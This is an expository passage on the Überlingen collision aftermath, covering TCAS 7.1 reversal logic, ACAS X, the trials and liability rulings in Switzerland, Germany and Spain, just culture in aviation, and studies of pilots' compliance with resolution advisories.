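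Estimates of how often this happened vary widely. Chabert estimates that aircraft in European airspace would experience the problem 4.7 times per million flight hours. The project's French radar recordings covered about 600,000 flight hours in four months, and at that level of traffic the estimate implies about eight affected aircraft a year over France alone. But a later Eurocontrol study, reported by FlightGlobal, found only eight other events in all of Europe over five years. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, refers to as many as seven a year. The monitoring may have missed many events, or Chabert's estimate may have been too high.

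In 2000 the analysts proposed a correction, CP112, which relaxed the conditions for a reversal when a unit detected that its own aircraft was manoeuvring against the RA. Because of the rule on Mode S addresses, this helped only when the disobeying crew's aircraft had the lower address, which was about half of all cases. In an American simulation, CP112 also worsened the outcome in one type of encounter. In the second half of 2002 the analysts found a related fault that CP112 did not correct, in encounters where only one aircraft had working RAs.

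At Überlingen, the aircraft whose crew disobeyed TCAS had the lower address. The BFU reports a Eurocontrol analysis which found that CP112 would have produced a reversal, and enough vertical distance if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Chabert says only that the change could have helped by making a reversal possible. But CP112 was still a proposal on 1 July 2002, which bears on the manufacturers' liability. Even rapid approval in 2000 would have left little time to test the new software and install it in both aircraft.

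### How version 7.1 detects the problem

In May 2003, Eurocontrol began work on an improved proposal, CP112E, which became the basis of the reversal logic in TCAS II version 7.1. According to Chabert, CP112E no longer requires the aircraft to be 100 feet apart before a reversal. Instead, it checks whether the two aircraft are close in height and both climbing or both descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute. The check starts ten seconds after the first RA and stops when fewer than four seconds remain before the CPA.

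The computer first projects both aircraft to the CPA at their current vertical speeds, allowing for error in the other aircraft's speed. A reversal becomes possible if the projection leaves less than 120 feet between them in the intended direction. This must happen in at least two of three successive calculations, so that one bad measurement does not trigger a reversal. Because this test can run on the aircraft that is obeying its RA, it avoids the restriction that had limited CP112.

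If this test does not lead to a reversal, the computer checks whether its own crew is doing the opposite of what the RA requires. For a "climb" RA, that means descending at more than 1,200 feet per minute. If so, the computer stops assuming that the crew is following the RA and uses the aircraft's actual vertical speed in its prediction. This corrects version 7's assumption of compliance, which could make an RA look effective even when the crew disregarded it.

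An online article, *TCAS II version 7.1*, explains that the reversal is for the aircraft that has been following its RA. The other crew can continue their manoeuvre, because the new RA agrees with it. When only one aircraft has TCAS, version 7.1 can reverse its RA if the other aircraft moves in the same vertical direction. Version 7 could not do this while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, a restriction that Chabert thinks the designers left in by oversight.

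### Whether it would have prevented the collision

In the Überlingen data, both aircraft first exceeded the required descent rates at 21:35:08, 24 seconds before the collision. The other tests might have delayed a reversal by several seconds. Suppose it had come at 21:35:14 and the Tupolev had kept descending as it did. If the Boeing's captain had responded within two and a half seconds, with the acceleration TCAS expects for a reversal, the Boeing would have passed about 850 feet above the Tupolev. If he had pulled up only as gently as he had earlier pushed down, it would still have cleared the Tupolev by close to 500 feet.

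Version 7.1 would therefore probably have prevented the collision, but only if the Boeing's captain had abandoned a descent that TCAS had told him to steepen four seconds earlier. He probably would have, since he had responded promptly to the earlier advisories. The controller's orders would have been less of an obstacle because they were addressed to the Tupolev, and its new RA would have matched them.

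To estimate the wider benefit, Chabert ran the old and new logic through large sets of simulated encounters. He measured the result as a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS}}{\text{probability of a near mid-air collision without TCAS}}$$

A near mid-air collision here means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. One set of encounters came from an ICAO model that tests the logic severely but does not represent any real airspace. The other set was based on French and British radar data.

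| Situation | ICAO model, version 7 | ICAO model, with CP112E | European model, version 7 | European model, with CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their RAs | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One crew does not follow its RAs | 11.0% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 9.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 12.5% |

When one crew did not follow its RAs, CP112E cut the remaining risk by 36% in the ICAO model and by 12% in the more realistic European one. Chabert found no encounters in which the new logic caused a near-collision. Even with CP112E, the risk in the European model was about seven times higher when one crew ignored its RAs than when both complied. All these figures assume perfect tracking of the other aircraft.

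American researchers also tested the change. MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with the FAA's technical centre on simulations designed to expose the limits of the logic (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) then assessed the upgrade with a newer model of encounters in US airspace.

### From "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

The second change in version 7.1, CP115, concerned an advisory that played no part at Überlingen. When an aircraft was climbing or descending towards another, version 7 often called "adjust vertical speed, adjust". The crew was supposed to reduce the vertical speed to a rate shown on the instrument, but the call did not specify whether to increase or reduce it. According to NBAA (2012), the American business aviation association, Eurocontrol found that pilots often increased it instead.

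Even pilots who understood the call could climb or descend through their assigned level. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) describes crews who did so while following the green arc on the instrument. In one example, TCAS instructs a crew climbing at 2,500 feet per minute to slow to 500. They continue at the lower rate through their assigned level, FL 210, and an aircraft at FL 220 receives a "climb" RA.

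Version 7.1 replaces the call with "level off, level off". The required vertical speed is now zero, and the pilot can understand the call without interpreting the instrument. For a crew about to reach its assigned level, the new advisory is also close to what the clearance already requires, so it should reduce conflicts with the controller as well as mistakes.

### Fifteen years to a required upgrade

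RTCA, the American body that writes the technical standards for TCAS, published version 7.1 as DO-185B in June 2008. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, followed with ED-143 in September. The new version works with older ones, so airlines could upgrade their aircraft one at a time.

FlightGlobal reported that EASA proposed to require version 7.1 on new aircraft by March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015. The European Union adopted those deadlines in Regulation 1332/2011, setting each on the first of the month. The last European deadline came more than 15 years after the discovery of SA01 and more than 13 years after Überlingen.

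Eurocontrol had called the upgrade urgent and, according to FlightGlobal, put the risk in Europe at one mid-air collision every three years. That seems high compared with the current worldwide rate for jet transport aircraft, which Katz and colleagues put at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. At about 75 million flight hours a year, that is one collision worldwide in almost nine years. The upgrade may explain part of the difference, but collisions are too rare to measure how much.

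The delay had technical causes as well as regulatory ones. TCAS applies many if-then rules to straight-line projections of the aircraft's paths. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can affect both the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to foresee, so even small changes need extensive analysis. CP112E had to loosen the conditions for some reversals and tighten them for others.

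### ACAS X and its calculated advisories

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, does not depend on engineers to write a separate rule for each situation. They specify how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable different outcomes are, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation in advance. Its version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, uses the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS. Katz and colleagues classify the method as dynamic programming, which can be written in general form as:

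$$J(s) = \min_a \left[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \right]$$

The state $s$ describes the encounter, including the relative height, the vertical speeds, the time remaining and the advisory already in force. $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of choosing advisory $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the encounter then moves to state $s'$. $J(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ onward. A near-collision has a very high cost, and an alert or a reversal has a much lower one. The computer calculates backwards from the end of the encounter and stores the results in tables that the unit on the aircraft can search quickly.

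This approach assigns a penalty to a reversal instead of using four fixed conditions to permit or forbid it. If both aircraft are descending, the expected penalty for keeping the original RA rises until a reversal becomes the better choice. The engineers still influence how often reversals happen, because they set the penalties.

The method can also allow for pilots who respond late or not at all. TCAS assumes that a pilot starts to manoeuvre after five seconds, whereas a probabilistic model can include a chance of his starting in each second, so that the advisories account for the possibility that he has not yet moved. ACAS X also allows for uncertainty in measurements. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS uses a single estimate of where the other aircraft is, while ACAS X uses a set of possible positions and movements weighted by probability. Crews can still ignore the advisories, and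 the quality of the advisories depends on how well the model represents pilots and aircraft.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory used formal verification, a method based on mathematical proof, to check development versions of ACAS X. They proved the conditions under which an advisory keeps two aircraft safely apart in a simplified model of flight, then compared the system's advisory tables with those conditions. The advisories were safe in many situations, but in some the aircraft could come too close even if the pilot complied. The basic proof assumed that the other aircraft kept a constant vertical speed, so it did not cover an encounter like Überlingen, where the other aircraft began to descend just as the RA sounded.

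Airlines have less reason to hurry to adopt ACAS X than they had with version 7.1. ICAO proposed accepting ACAS X as another way to meet the ACAS II standard, without requiring states to replace TCAS. In 2025 Katz and colleagues described ACAS X as an accepted international standard but still called TCAS the mandated system. Engineers are still correcting version 7.1. Some units track distant aircraft by the positions those aircraft broadcast, and ICAO reports that jumps in this data have sometimes caused false RAs.

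## Trials, state liability and just culture

German law barred the BFU from assigning blame or liability, so those questions went to courts in Switzerland, Germany and Spain. The weakness in the reversal logic eventually came before the Spanish courts, where relatives of the dead were suing the makers of TCAS.

### The criminal trial in Bülach

On 7 August 2006 Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. They had agreed with the German public prosecutor to try the case in Switzerland, according to *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, a summary of the legal process. The trial opened on 15 May 2007 at the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, and all eight defendants pleaded not guilty. The prosecutors sought suspended prison sentences of six to 15 months for all eight, but on 4 September the court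 convicted only four.

| Defendant | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three managers of the control centre | Guilty | 12 months in prison each, suspended for two years |
| Project leader for the maintenance work | Guilty | Fine of 13,500 francs, suspended for two years |
| Second controller, who was on his break | Not guilty | – |
| Supervisor | Not guilty | – |
| System manager | Not guilty | – |
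| Technician | Not guilty | – |

Press reports differ on the project leader's sentence. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports 90 days in jail as well as the fine, while The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives the fine as only 150 francs. Both probably misreport a day fine, which Swiss courts calculate by multiplying a number of days by a daily rate. Ninety days at 150 francs comes to exactly 13,500 francs.

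On 24 February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect whose wife and two children had died in the Tupolev, killed Peter Nielsen, the controller who had handled both aircraft. He stabbed Nielsen at Nielsen's home in Kloten, near Zurich. In October 2005 a Zurich court found Kaloyev guilty of intentional killing and sentenced him to eight years in prison (Swissinfo, *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*, 2007). A higher court later reduced the sentence, citing diminished responsibility, and he left prison in November 2007.

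Several defendants blamed Nielsen for the collision, according to Swissinfo's *Skyguide trial hears testimonies*. The presiding judge, Rainer Hohler, said in his verdict that none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that someone else could have prevented the disaster. The court held that having two controllers on duty would have prevented the collision, and it blamed the three managers for tolerating the practice of leaving one alone. It also found that managers had known the repairs would make Nielsen's work harder.

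One ground for the acquittals was that controllers commonly worked alone when traffic was light. This helped the employees who had followed the custom, but counted against the managers who could have ended it. The distinction is sensible, because the second controller had rested when his colleagues usually did and had no authority over the roster.

The other ground was that nobody could prove Nielsen had lacked access to the information he needed. This is compatible with the BFU's finding that neither the supervisor nor the system manager had explained what the maintenance would switch off. The bureau only had to establish that the briefing was poor, whereas a criminal court also had to be satisfied that a particular person had failed in a duty and that this failure had contributed to the deaths.

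The court convicted the project leader even though the BFU had left the maintenance work out of its formal list of causes. A court can convict someone of negligent manslaughter only if his negligence helped cause a death, so the judges must have treated the work, or the way he organised it, as a cause.

The prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, reasoning that he had not known about the conditions in the control room and was not directly responsible for them. They could not charge the company, because Switzerland introduced corporate criminal liability only in October 2003. Middle managers therefore stood trial for what the BFU had described as a failure of the company's management and quality assurance.

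Nobody appealed. Skyguide's interim chief executive, Francis Schubert, took note of the verdict but said the company remained convinced that the causes were primarily systemic. Some Russian commentators called the sentences too mild.

### Germany's liability for a Swiss controller

Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for the loss of its aircraft and asked to be released from claims by third parties, such as the victims' families. On 27 July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz ruled that Germany was liable for mistakes made in a Swiss control room and had to compensate the airline.

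The argument began with Article 87d of the German constitution, which then required the federal government to run air traffic administration through its own bodies. Controlling traffic counted as a sovereign task, like policing, and Germany could hand it to a foreign company only with a valid legal basis. Germany had let Skyguide control part of its southern airspace without one. *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (DW, 2006) quotes the court's finding that Germany had therefore "never effectively transferred" the task to Switzerland. The controller in Zurich had been performing a German task, so Germany was liable for his mistakes. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes the court's conclusion that Germany could not point to Skyguide's liability instead.

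The defective delegation increased Germany's liability. Otherwise, a state could escape responsibility for its airspace by delegating the work unlawfully, and the injured party would have to sue abroad.

A treaty would have provided the missing basis, and the two countries had signed one in Bern on 18 October 2001. The bill to approve it in the Bundestag, the German parliament, covered air traffic control over part of southern Germany and noise from Zurich airport. The treaty failed because of the noise provisions. Germany had opened the negotiations in 1998 mainly to limit the number of approaches over its territory, and had threatened to take back control of the airspace, according to *Erläuternder Bericht für die Vernehmlassung*, a Swiss government report on a later treaty. The lower house of the Swiss parliament refused to take up the 2001 treaty in June 2002, weeks before the collision,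 and the upper house rejected it in March 2003. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, also opposed it, because it thought the treaty gave southern Germany too little relief from noise.

The Konstanz court left the amount of compensation open. AviationPros' *Germany to pay damages to Russian airline for 2002 collision* reports that the airline had asked for €2.6 million and that the court was waiting for a ruling from the Russian legal authorities. DHL and 19 insurance companies also had a €36 million claim pending against Germany. Germany appealed, but in late 2013 it settled with the airline before a higher court had decided the legal issues. The first-instance ruling is therefore persuasive but lacks the authority of an appeal judgment.

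Skyguide's insurer, Winterthur, sued Bashkirian Airlines for €2.5 million, arguing that the Tupolev's pilots should have avoided the Boeing and were partly to blame. The Konstanz court rejected the claim in September 2008. Expatica (2008) reported the ruling and named the insurer as AXA, which had since taken over Winterthur. In 2006 the court had also found the pilots not at fault, whereas the BFU had listed their descent against the RA as an immediate cause. The two findings are compatible because a pilot can contribute to an accident without being negligent, and under the Tupolev's manual, the crew were to carry out all of the controller's instructions.

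### How Germany repaired the legal basis

Soon after the Konstanz ruling, Germany's president refused to sign a law reorganising German air traffic control, which parliament had passed in April 2006. Like the court, he interpreted Article 87d of the constitution strictly, which made the court's view hard to dismiss as an isolated one. In his view, only federal authorities or organisations belonging to the federal administration could provide air traffic control.

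The government responded by proposing a constitutional amendment, set out in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 87d)* (2009), that would let foreign air navigation organisations work in German airspace if they were licensed under European Community law. A federal statute would settle the details. The government's main reason was Europe's plan to organise airspace in blocks that cross national borders. It also argued that, for practical and technical reasons, some German border areas had to be controlled from neighbouring countries, and that the amendment would create legal certainty there.

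Seven years after the collision and almost three after the Konstanz ruling, Baden-Württemberg, the state in which Überlingen lies, objected to the proposed amendment to Article 87d of the Basic Law. In the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 87d)* (2009), it argued that sovereign control tasks could cross a border only through a treaty or an intergovernmental institution. It said that neither existed for Skyguide and that the company was working over southern Germany without being subject to German law. The state wanted the Bundesrat to reject the amendment, but the chamber asked only for the removal of one clause about European law.

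The Bundestag passed the amendment on 28 May 2009 by 459 votes to 59, with 44 abstentions, and it came into force on 1 August, according to the Bundestag's *Änderungen des Grundgesetzes seit 1949*. A companion bill changed the Air Traffic Act to let foreign organisations take on control tasks in Germany.

Germany therefore repaired the legal basis mainly through its own law. Germany and Switzerland signed a new treaty on Zurich airport on 4 September 2012, and deliberately separated the noise dispute from the control of southern German airspace. They left Skyguide and its German counterpart, DFS, to organise approach procedures together and settle their cooperation by contract. The Swiss parliament approved the treaty, but Germany suspended ratification. A broader treaty, in force for Switzerland since 1 June 2013, puts both countries in a common airspace block with France and the Benelux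 states. It provides a treaty framework for cross-border control, but it is not the bilateral agreement on Skyguide's work that failed in 2002 and 2003.

Permission to control traffic across a border leaves open who pays after an accident. In its 2009 bill, the German government raised the related problem that it could not integrate a foreign organisation into its administration as it could a domestic one, and so needed special rights to supervise and direct it. The Swiss aviation act (*Luftfahrtgesetz*), in the version of 1 January 2026, allows international agreements on air navigation to include terms on liability for damage. The states involved can therefore agree in advance who is liable, a question the Konstanz court had to decide from the constitution four years after the collision.

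### The families' claims and the makers of TCAS

Most families never went to trial against Skyguide. In 2003 Switzerland, Germany and Skyguide agreed to set up a compensation fund, without saying how much each would contribute (Swissinfo, *Crash victim families to receive compensation*, 2003). The first out-of-court settlement covered the families of twelve victims, but Skyguide's lawyer declined to give the amounts (Swissinfo, *Skyguide starts to pay crash victim families*, 2003).

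Other relatives sought higher payments in the Swiss courts, and in 2011 the Federal Supreme Court rejected a final appeal by 51 of them. Swissinfo reported that the judges found the compensation appropriate and in line with awards in comparable cases. The bereavement payments were about 30,000 to 36,000 francs.

A group of relatives also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the TCAS 2000. They first sued in the United States, where a judge declined to hear the case on the ground of *forum non conveniens*, meaning that a foreign court was better placed to hear it. They then sued in Barcelona, the Tupolev's destination. A trial court there gave judgment on 3 March 2010, an appeal court on 7 May 2012, and Spain's Supreme Court on 13 January 2015, in *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015).

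The relatives alleged that the TCAS design was defective because the units had not reversed their RAs when both aircraft were descending. They also alleged that the manual was defective because it did not tell pilots clearly enough to follow TCAS over a controller.

The Spanish judges first had to decide which country's law applied. They used the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability, which covers damage caused by a product, by a misleading description of it or by inadequate instructions. Under the convention, courts look for a country with more than one link to the case, such as the place of the injury and the victim's home. If there is none, they apply the law of the manufacturer's principal place of business, unless the claimant relies on the law of the place of injury. The collision had happened in Germany, the victims had lived in Russia and the manufacturers were American, so the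 Spanish courts applied American law.

The manufacturers' main defences were that TCAS met the civil aviation rules and could not be installed without official approval, and that air traffic control had caused the accident. The Spanish courts nevertheless held them liable. A controller's error does not by itself clear a manufacturer, because a defective product can also be a cause of the same accident.

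The argument that regulators approved the product is stronger for TCAS than for most products. A manufacturer cannot improve the reversal logic of its own units independently, because the logic belongs to a common standard that regulators must approve, and in July 2002 Eurocontrol's correction was still a proposal. But the companies wrote their own manual, including the ambiguous word "backup". The same manual also gave the RA priority over the clearance, which weakens the complaint about the instructions.

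The Spanish outcome is consistent with the BFU's finding that both TCAS units worked as designed, because a product can work as its designers intended and still have a defective design.

### Just culture and the controllers

None of these courts had to consider how a conviction or an award would affect safety. In aviation, that question is addressed by just culture, the principle that staff should not be punished for honest errors in line with their experience and training, but that gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. EU Regulation 376/2014, on the reporting of aviation incidents, defines it in nearly the same terms. The principle is meant to encourage staff to report their errors, since most errors cause no accident and an organisation often learns of them only from the person who made them.

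Under this definition, Nielsen's mistakes look like honest errors, given the conditions he was working in, but it is far from certain that this would have protected him in court. According to DW, he was under investigation when he died, and Swiss law punishes ordinary as well as gross negligence when it causes a death.

The same low threshold allowed the Bülach court to convict the managers without finding gross negligence, so the verdict does not show that they had crossed the line for punishment under just culture. They had tolerated the night custom for years, which is quite different from a slip made in seconds, but the outside audit of December 2000 had given them no warning. Their case is closer to the line than any controller's in this history, though it is not clear which side it falls on.

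The Japanese convictions are much harder to reconcile with just culture. Prosecutors charged the trainee and his supervisor with professional negligence causing injury over the near-collision above Suruga Bay. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both in 2006, but the Tokyo High Court convicted them in April 2008, sentencing the trainee to one year in prison and the supervisor to 18 months, with both sentences suspended for three years. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010, with one justice dissenting.

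The trainee had mixed up two flight numbers, and his supervisor had failed to notice. Neither had broken a rule on purpose or taken an obvious risk, and a second controller and a readback are meant to catch such slips. In a just culture, people would have asked why those checks failed.

The main legal dispute was whether the captain's decision to keep descending against his RA was extraordinary. If it was, the defence could argue that he, and not the controllers, had caused the injuries. The Supreme Court held that it was not, because the controller's order had strongly influenced him and the rules of the time did not make his choice abnormal. The controllers were thus convicted partly because the rules on TCAS were vague. Their defence would be stronger under the clearer rule in place since 2003.

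### Does prosecution suppress reporting?

Controllers' associations argue that prosecutions make people hide mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 to give people who reported incidents confidentiality and protection from punishment. Reports from its controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so the protection alone cannot explain the increase.

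Prosecuting controllers may also have discouraged incident reporting in the Netherlands. Prosecutors there took three controllers to court over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off because a towed aircraft was crossing the runway. Dutch controllers said that incident reports then fell by about half. But they had an interest in opposing such prosecutions, and a fall in one country over a short period could have other causes.

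Skyguide's history suggests that fear of prosecution is only one reason controllers may not report incidents. The controllers who distrusted its internal reporting scheme feared their employer, so a ban on prosecution would not have reassured them.

The argument for prosecution is that victims and their families are owed an account of who was responsible. The BFU could not give them one, and the settlements with Skyguide were confidential. The trial in Bülach established in public which managers had let controllers continue to work alone at night. One relative, Vladimir Savchuk, welcomed the verdict as a warning to others rather than as a punishment for the accused. The Independent reported that the judges spoke of a "climate of negligence" at Skyguide, and that seven of the eight defendants still worked there.

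There is less evidence that the verdict made flying safer. In July 2002, five years before the court ruled, the Swiss regulator ordered that two controllers be on duty, and in 2005 it decided to introduce licences for the technicians who maintain air traffic control systems. The threat of prosecution may have encouraged some of these reforms, but the verdict came too late to have caused them. The verdict was valuable because it held people accountable, which is a sufficient reason for a trial but a separate aim from preventing accidents.

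The trial also did not visibly obstruct the investigation, and Nielsen had given investigators four interviews. But one controller's cooperation after a catastrophe is weak evidence of how controllers would act after routine incidents, where nobody may learn what happened unless a controller reports it.

In the Japanese case, the defence argued to the Supreme Court that prosecution reduces reporting. Justice Kōji Miyakawa discussed this argument in a concurring opinion but did not accept it as a reason to exempt the controllers from criminal liability. Even if prosecution does reduce reporting, a court has no obvious authority to acquit someone who is guilty under criminal law, and only a legislature can decide that safety information matters more than a conviction.

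### What the law protects in 2026

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires controllers, pilots and other aviation staff to report certain incidents within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of those reports, and authorities may not use them to attribute blame. The protection covers ordinary carelessness, but it ends if someone acted wilfully or showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

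The protection against legal proceedings is weaker. Member states must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches of the law that they learn of only because someone reported them, but this duty does not override national criminal law. A prosecutor who hears of an incident from a passenger, a newspaper or a published investigation can still act. Serious incidents usually become public, so the regulation offers the least protection after them.

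Switzerland applies the regulation through its air transport agreement with the EU, but negligently disrupting public transport is still a crime under its criminal code. The offence requires only that someone put lives in danger, so prosecutors can bring a case even when nobody is hurt. They did so after a Ryanair and a TAP aircraft came too close to each other over Switzerland in April 2013. The Federal Criminal Court convicted the Skyguide controller, and the Federal Supreme Court upheld the verdict in June 2019.

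The incident happened before the regulation applied, but the result could be the same in 2026. A prosecutor can prove such a case without the controller's report, because the radar data and radio recordings show what he did.

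## Whether pilots follow advisories

Long after ICAO told pilots to follow RAs even against a controller's instruction, crews in Europe were flying only about half of them correctly. In a study for Eurocontrol, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 12 months of radar recordings from before mid-2020, covering more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. An aircraft's transponder reports an active RA when a ground radar interrogates it, so they could find the RAs and check how each aircraft moved afterwards. They examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, because a crew may not have time to respond to a shorter one.

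They scored the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 or 12 seconds after the RA with the speed the RA required. Method B allows the crew 5 seconds to react and an acceleration of 0.25 g, then checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it could have by then.

| Response | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
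| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | No such category | No such category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| RAs scored | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

### How the definition changes the result

The table's most alarming figure is the 34% of crews who appear to have flown the opposite way, but nine-tenths of these cases were "level off" RAs, which Method A treats too strictly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice by the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeated the figure. The aircraft in these cases were typically climbing or descending fast, in one group at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average. If a pilot climbing at that rate starts to level off after five seconds, at 0.25 g, the climb slows by about 480 feet per minute each second. At eight seconds the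 aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so Method A counts this textbook response as opposite.

Method B has the reverse weakness, because it scores a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction by more than 300 feet per minute since the RA. A crew that keeps descending at the same rate during a "climb" RA therefore counts as "no response", although ICAO warns that this can also cause a collision.

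At Überlingen, the Boeing was descending at 377 feet per minute eight seconds after the RAs, according to the Tupolev's TCAS memory. Method B would have required about 1,150, so the Boeing captain's response counts as too weak under either method, even though the BFU judged that he reacted correctly. The Tupolev's response counts as opposite under both, but only because its descent was still steepening when the RA came. If the crew had begun descending earlier and settled at a constant rate, their response would have counted as no response under Method B.

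Method B is the better measure of how well crews respond overall. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B's indicators to a data dashboard for airlines in 2025. Neither method gives a reliable count of crews who flew dangerously the wrong way.

The radar data also introduce errors, because the ground system updates its tracks every four seconds and smooths them, and the RA messages carry no time stamp. Flight recorder data would be more precise, and IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, written with Eurocontrol, explains how airlines can use them for this purpose. But outside researchers can rarely get those data, for commercial and legal reasons.

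### "Climb" and "descend"

About two-thirds of the RAs were "level off". Crews did much worse with the 270 "climb" and "descend" RAs, the kind issued at Überlingen. Under Method B at eight seconds, 31% of crews followed them, 39% responded too weakly, 3% responded too strongly, 23% did nothing and 3% moved the opposite way. Airbus, citing Eurocontrol data, gives a similar 33.7% for correct responses to these RAs. American radar data give higher figures, 41% for "climb" and 59% for "descend", but the studies use different definitions, so we can't tell from these figures whether American crews are better.

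Crews in level flight had the worst record. Of the 38 that received a "climb" or "descend" RA while level, as both crews did over Lake Constance, only two followed it and 24 did nothing. The sample is small, but a plausible reason is that a crew in level flight has to leave its assigned altitude to comply, often because of an aircraft that is about to level off 1,000 feet away anyway.

The study is also relevant to the reversal logic in version 7.1. TCAS issued five reversals as second RAs, and the crews followed two of them correctly. A third crew moved the right way but too strongly, a fourth responded too weakly, and the fifth went the opposite way. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they are a reason not to assume that a well-timed reversal will resolve an encounter.

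Michalski and Drozdowski then looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1 NM horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. After "climb" RAs, the average vertical distance was 625 feet in the two cases where the crew followed the advisory and 297 feet in the 17 cases where the crew did not respond. In one of those 17, the vertical distance was only 24 feet. The difference in averages is in the expected direction, but two cases are far too few for a reliable average.

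### What pilots report

Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a Eurocontrol and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which crews had not followed 15% of RAs and 6% of responses were in the opposite direction. Eurocontrol has also estimated that about 11% of RAs are not followed.

These figures may differ from the radar study's because a pilot who climbs at 800 feet per minute instead of 1,500 would probably say that he followed the RA. If weak and excessive responses count as following, crews failed to follow the RA in only 10% of the radar cases under Method B, which is close to what pilots report. Most crews therefore try to comply, but many respond too slowly or too gently. With "climb" and "descend" RAs, however, more than a quarter of crews made no move in the right direction.

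None of this shows whether compliance has improved since 2003, because the radar study has no earlier year for comparison. The newest monitoring counts RAs rather than pilots' responses to them. Crews in Switzerland have reported RAs more often since 2022 than before, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by BAZL, the Swiss aviation regulator. CANSO (2025), the association of air navigation companies, has global counts up to December 2025, when RAs declined.

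### Why crews still deviate

*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) models a pilot who combines the RA with information from the instruments and the view outside, considers a few possible manoeuvres and picks the one that seems best. This is a mathematical model rather than an observation of pilots, but it describes the captain over Suruga Bay fairly well. Under the rule, pilots must act on the RA without weighing it against other information, which is harder when that information seems good.

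Seeing the other aircraft was the most common reason pilots in the survey gave for not following an RA, accounting for 45% of the RAs they had not followed. Michalski and Drozdowski doubt that this explains much, because crews also failed to follow RAs at high altitude, where they are less likely to see the traffic in time. However, their figures partly support the pilots' explanation. Under Method A, 30% of responses to "climb" RAs were opposite below 10,000 feet, compared with 9% above. This could be because pilots were manoeuvring by eye, or because many aircraft at low altitude are already descending to land and need time to stop their descent.

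A controller's instruction can compete with the RA even if the controller says nothing more. Many people think pilots delay their response to a "level off" RA until they reach the level the controller has assigned. Some of the data fit this. Of the 66 crews who responded weakly to an upward "level off" at eight seconds, 35 were complying fully four seconds later. A crew that delays in this way obeys both the controller and TCAS, but puts the controller first, which uses up time the crew needs if the other aircraft is not where the controller thinks it is.

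*Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017), by Eurocontrol, lists controllers' instructions, the credibility of the RA and cooperation in the cockpit among the circumstances that affect a crew's response. Crews can handle conflicts between a controller and an RA well. BAZL gives the example of an airliner that was descending on approach when it received an RA to climb immediately, because a light aircraft was performing aerobatics below it. The A320 and 737 crews in Eurocontrol's 2007 example followed their RAs despite a controller's instructions. Both encounters were easier than the one at Überlingen because, as far as is known, no crew in either had already begun a manoeuvre that a controller had urgently ordered to avoid the same aircraft.

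Unnecessary RAs weaken pilots' trust in TCAS. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined 36,689 RAs in five American terminal areas (the airspace around major airports) to find out how often TCAS alerts crews whose aircraft are at a normal, safe vertical distance from each other. Katz and colleagues describe such nuisance alerts as a growing problem in dense terminal areas, where some pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by eye. A pilot whose previous RAs all concerned aircraft that were about to level off has some reason to expect the same of the next one, but cannot tell which RA is the exception.

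Other crews fear that the aircraft cannot perform the manoeuvre. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, says this usually happens when a heavy aircraft near its maximum altitude receives a "climb" RA. It advises pilots to do what they can, even if that only means staying level. The captain over Suruga Bay had the same fear.

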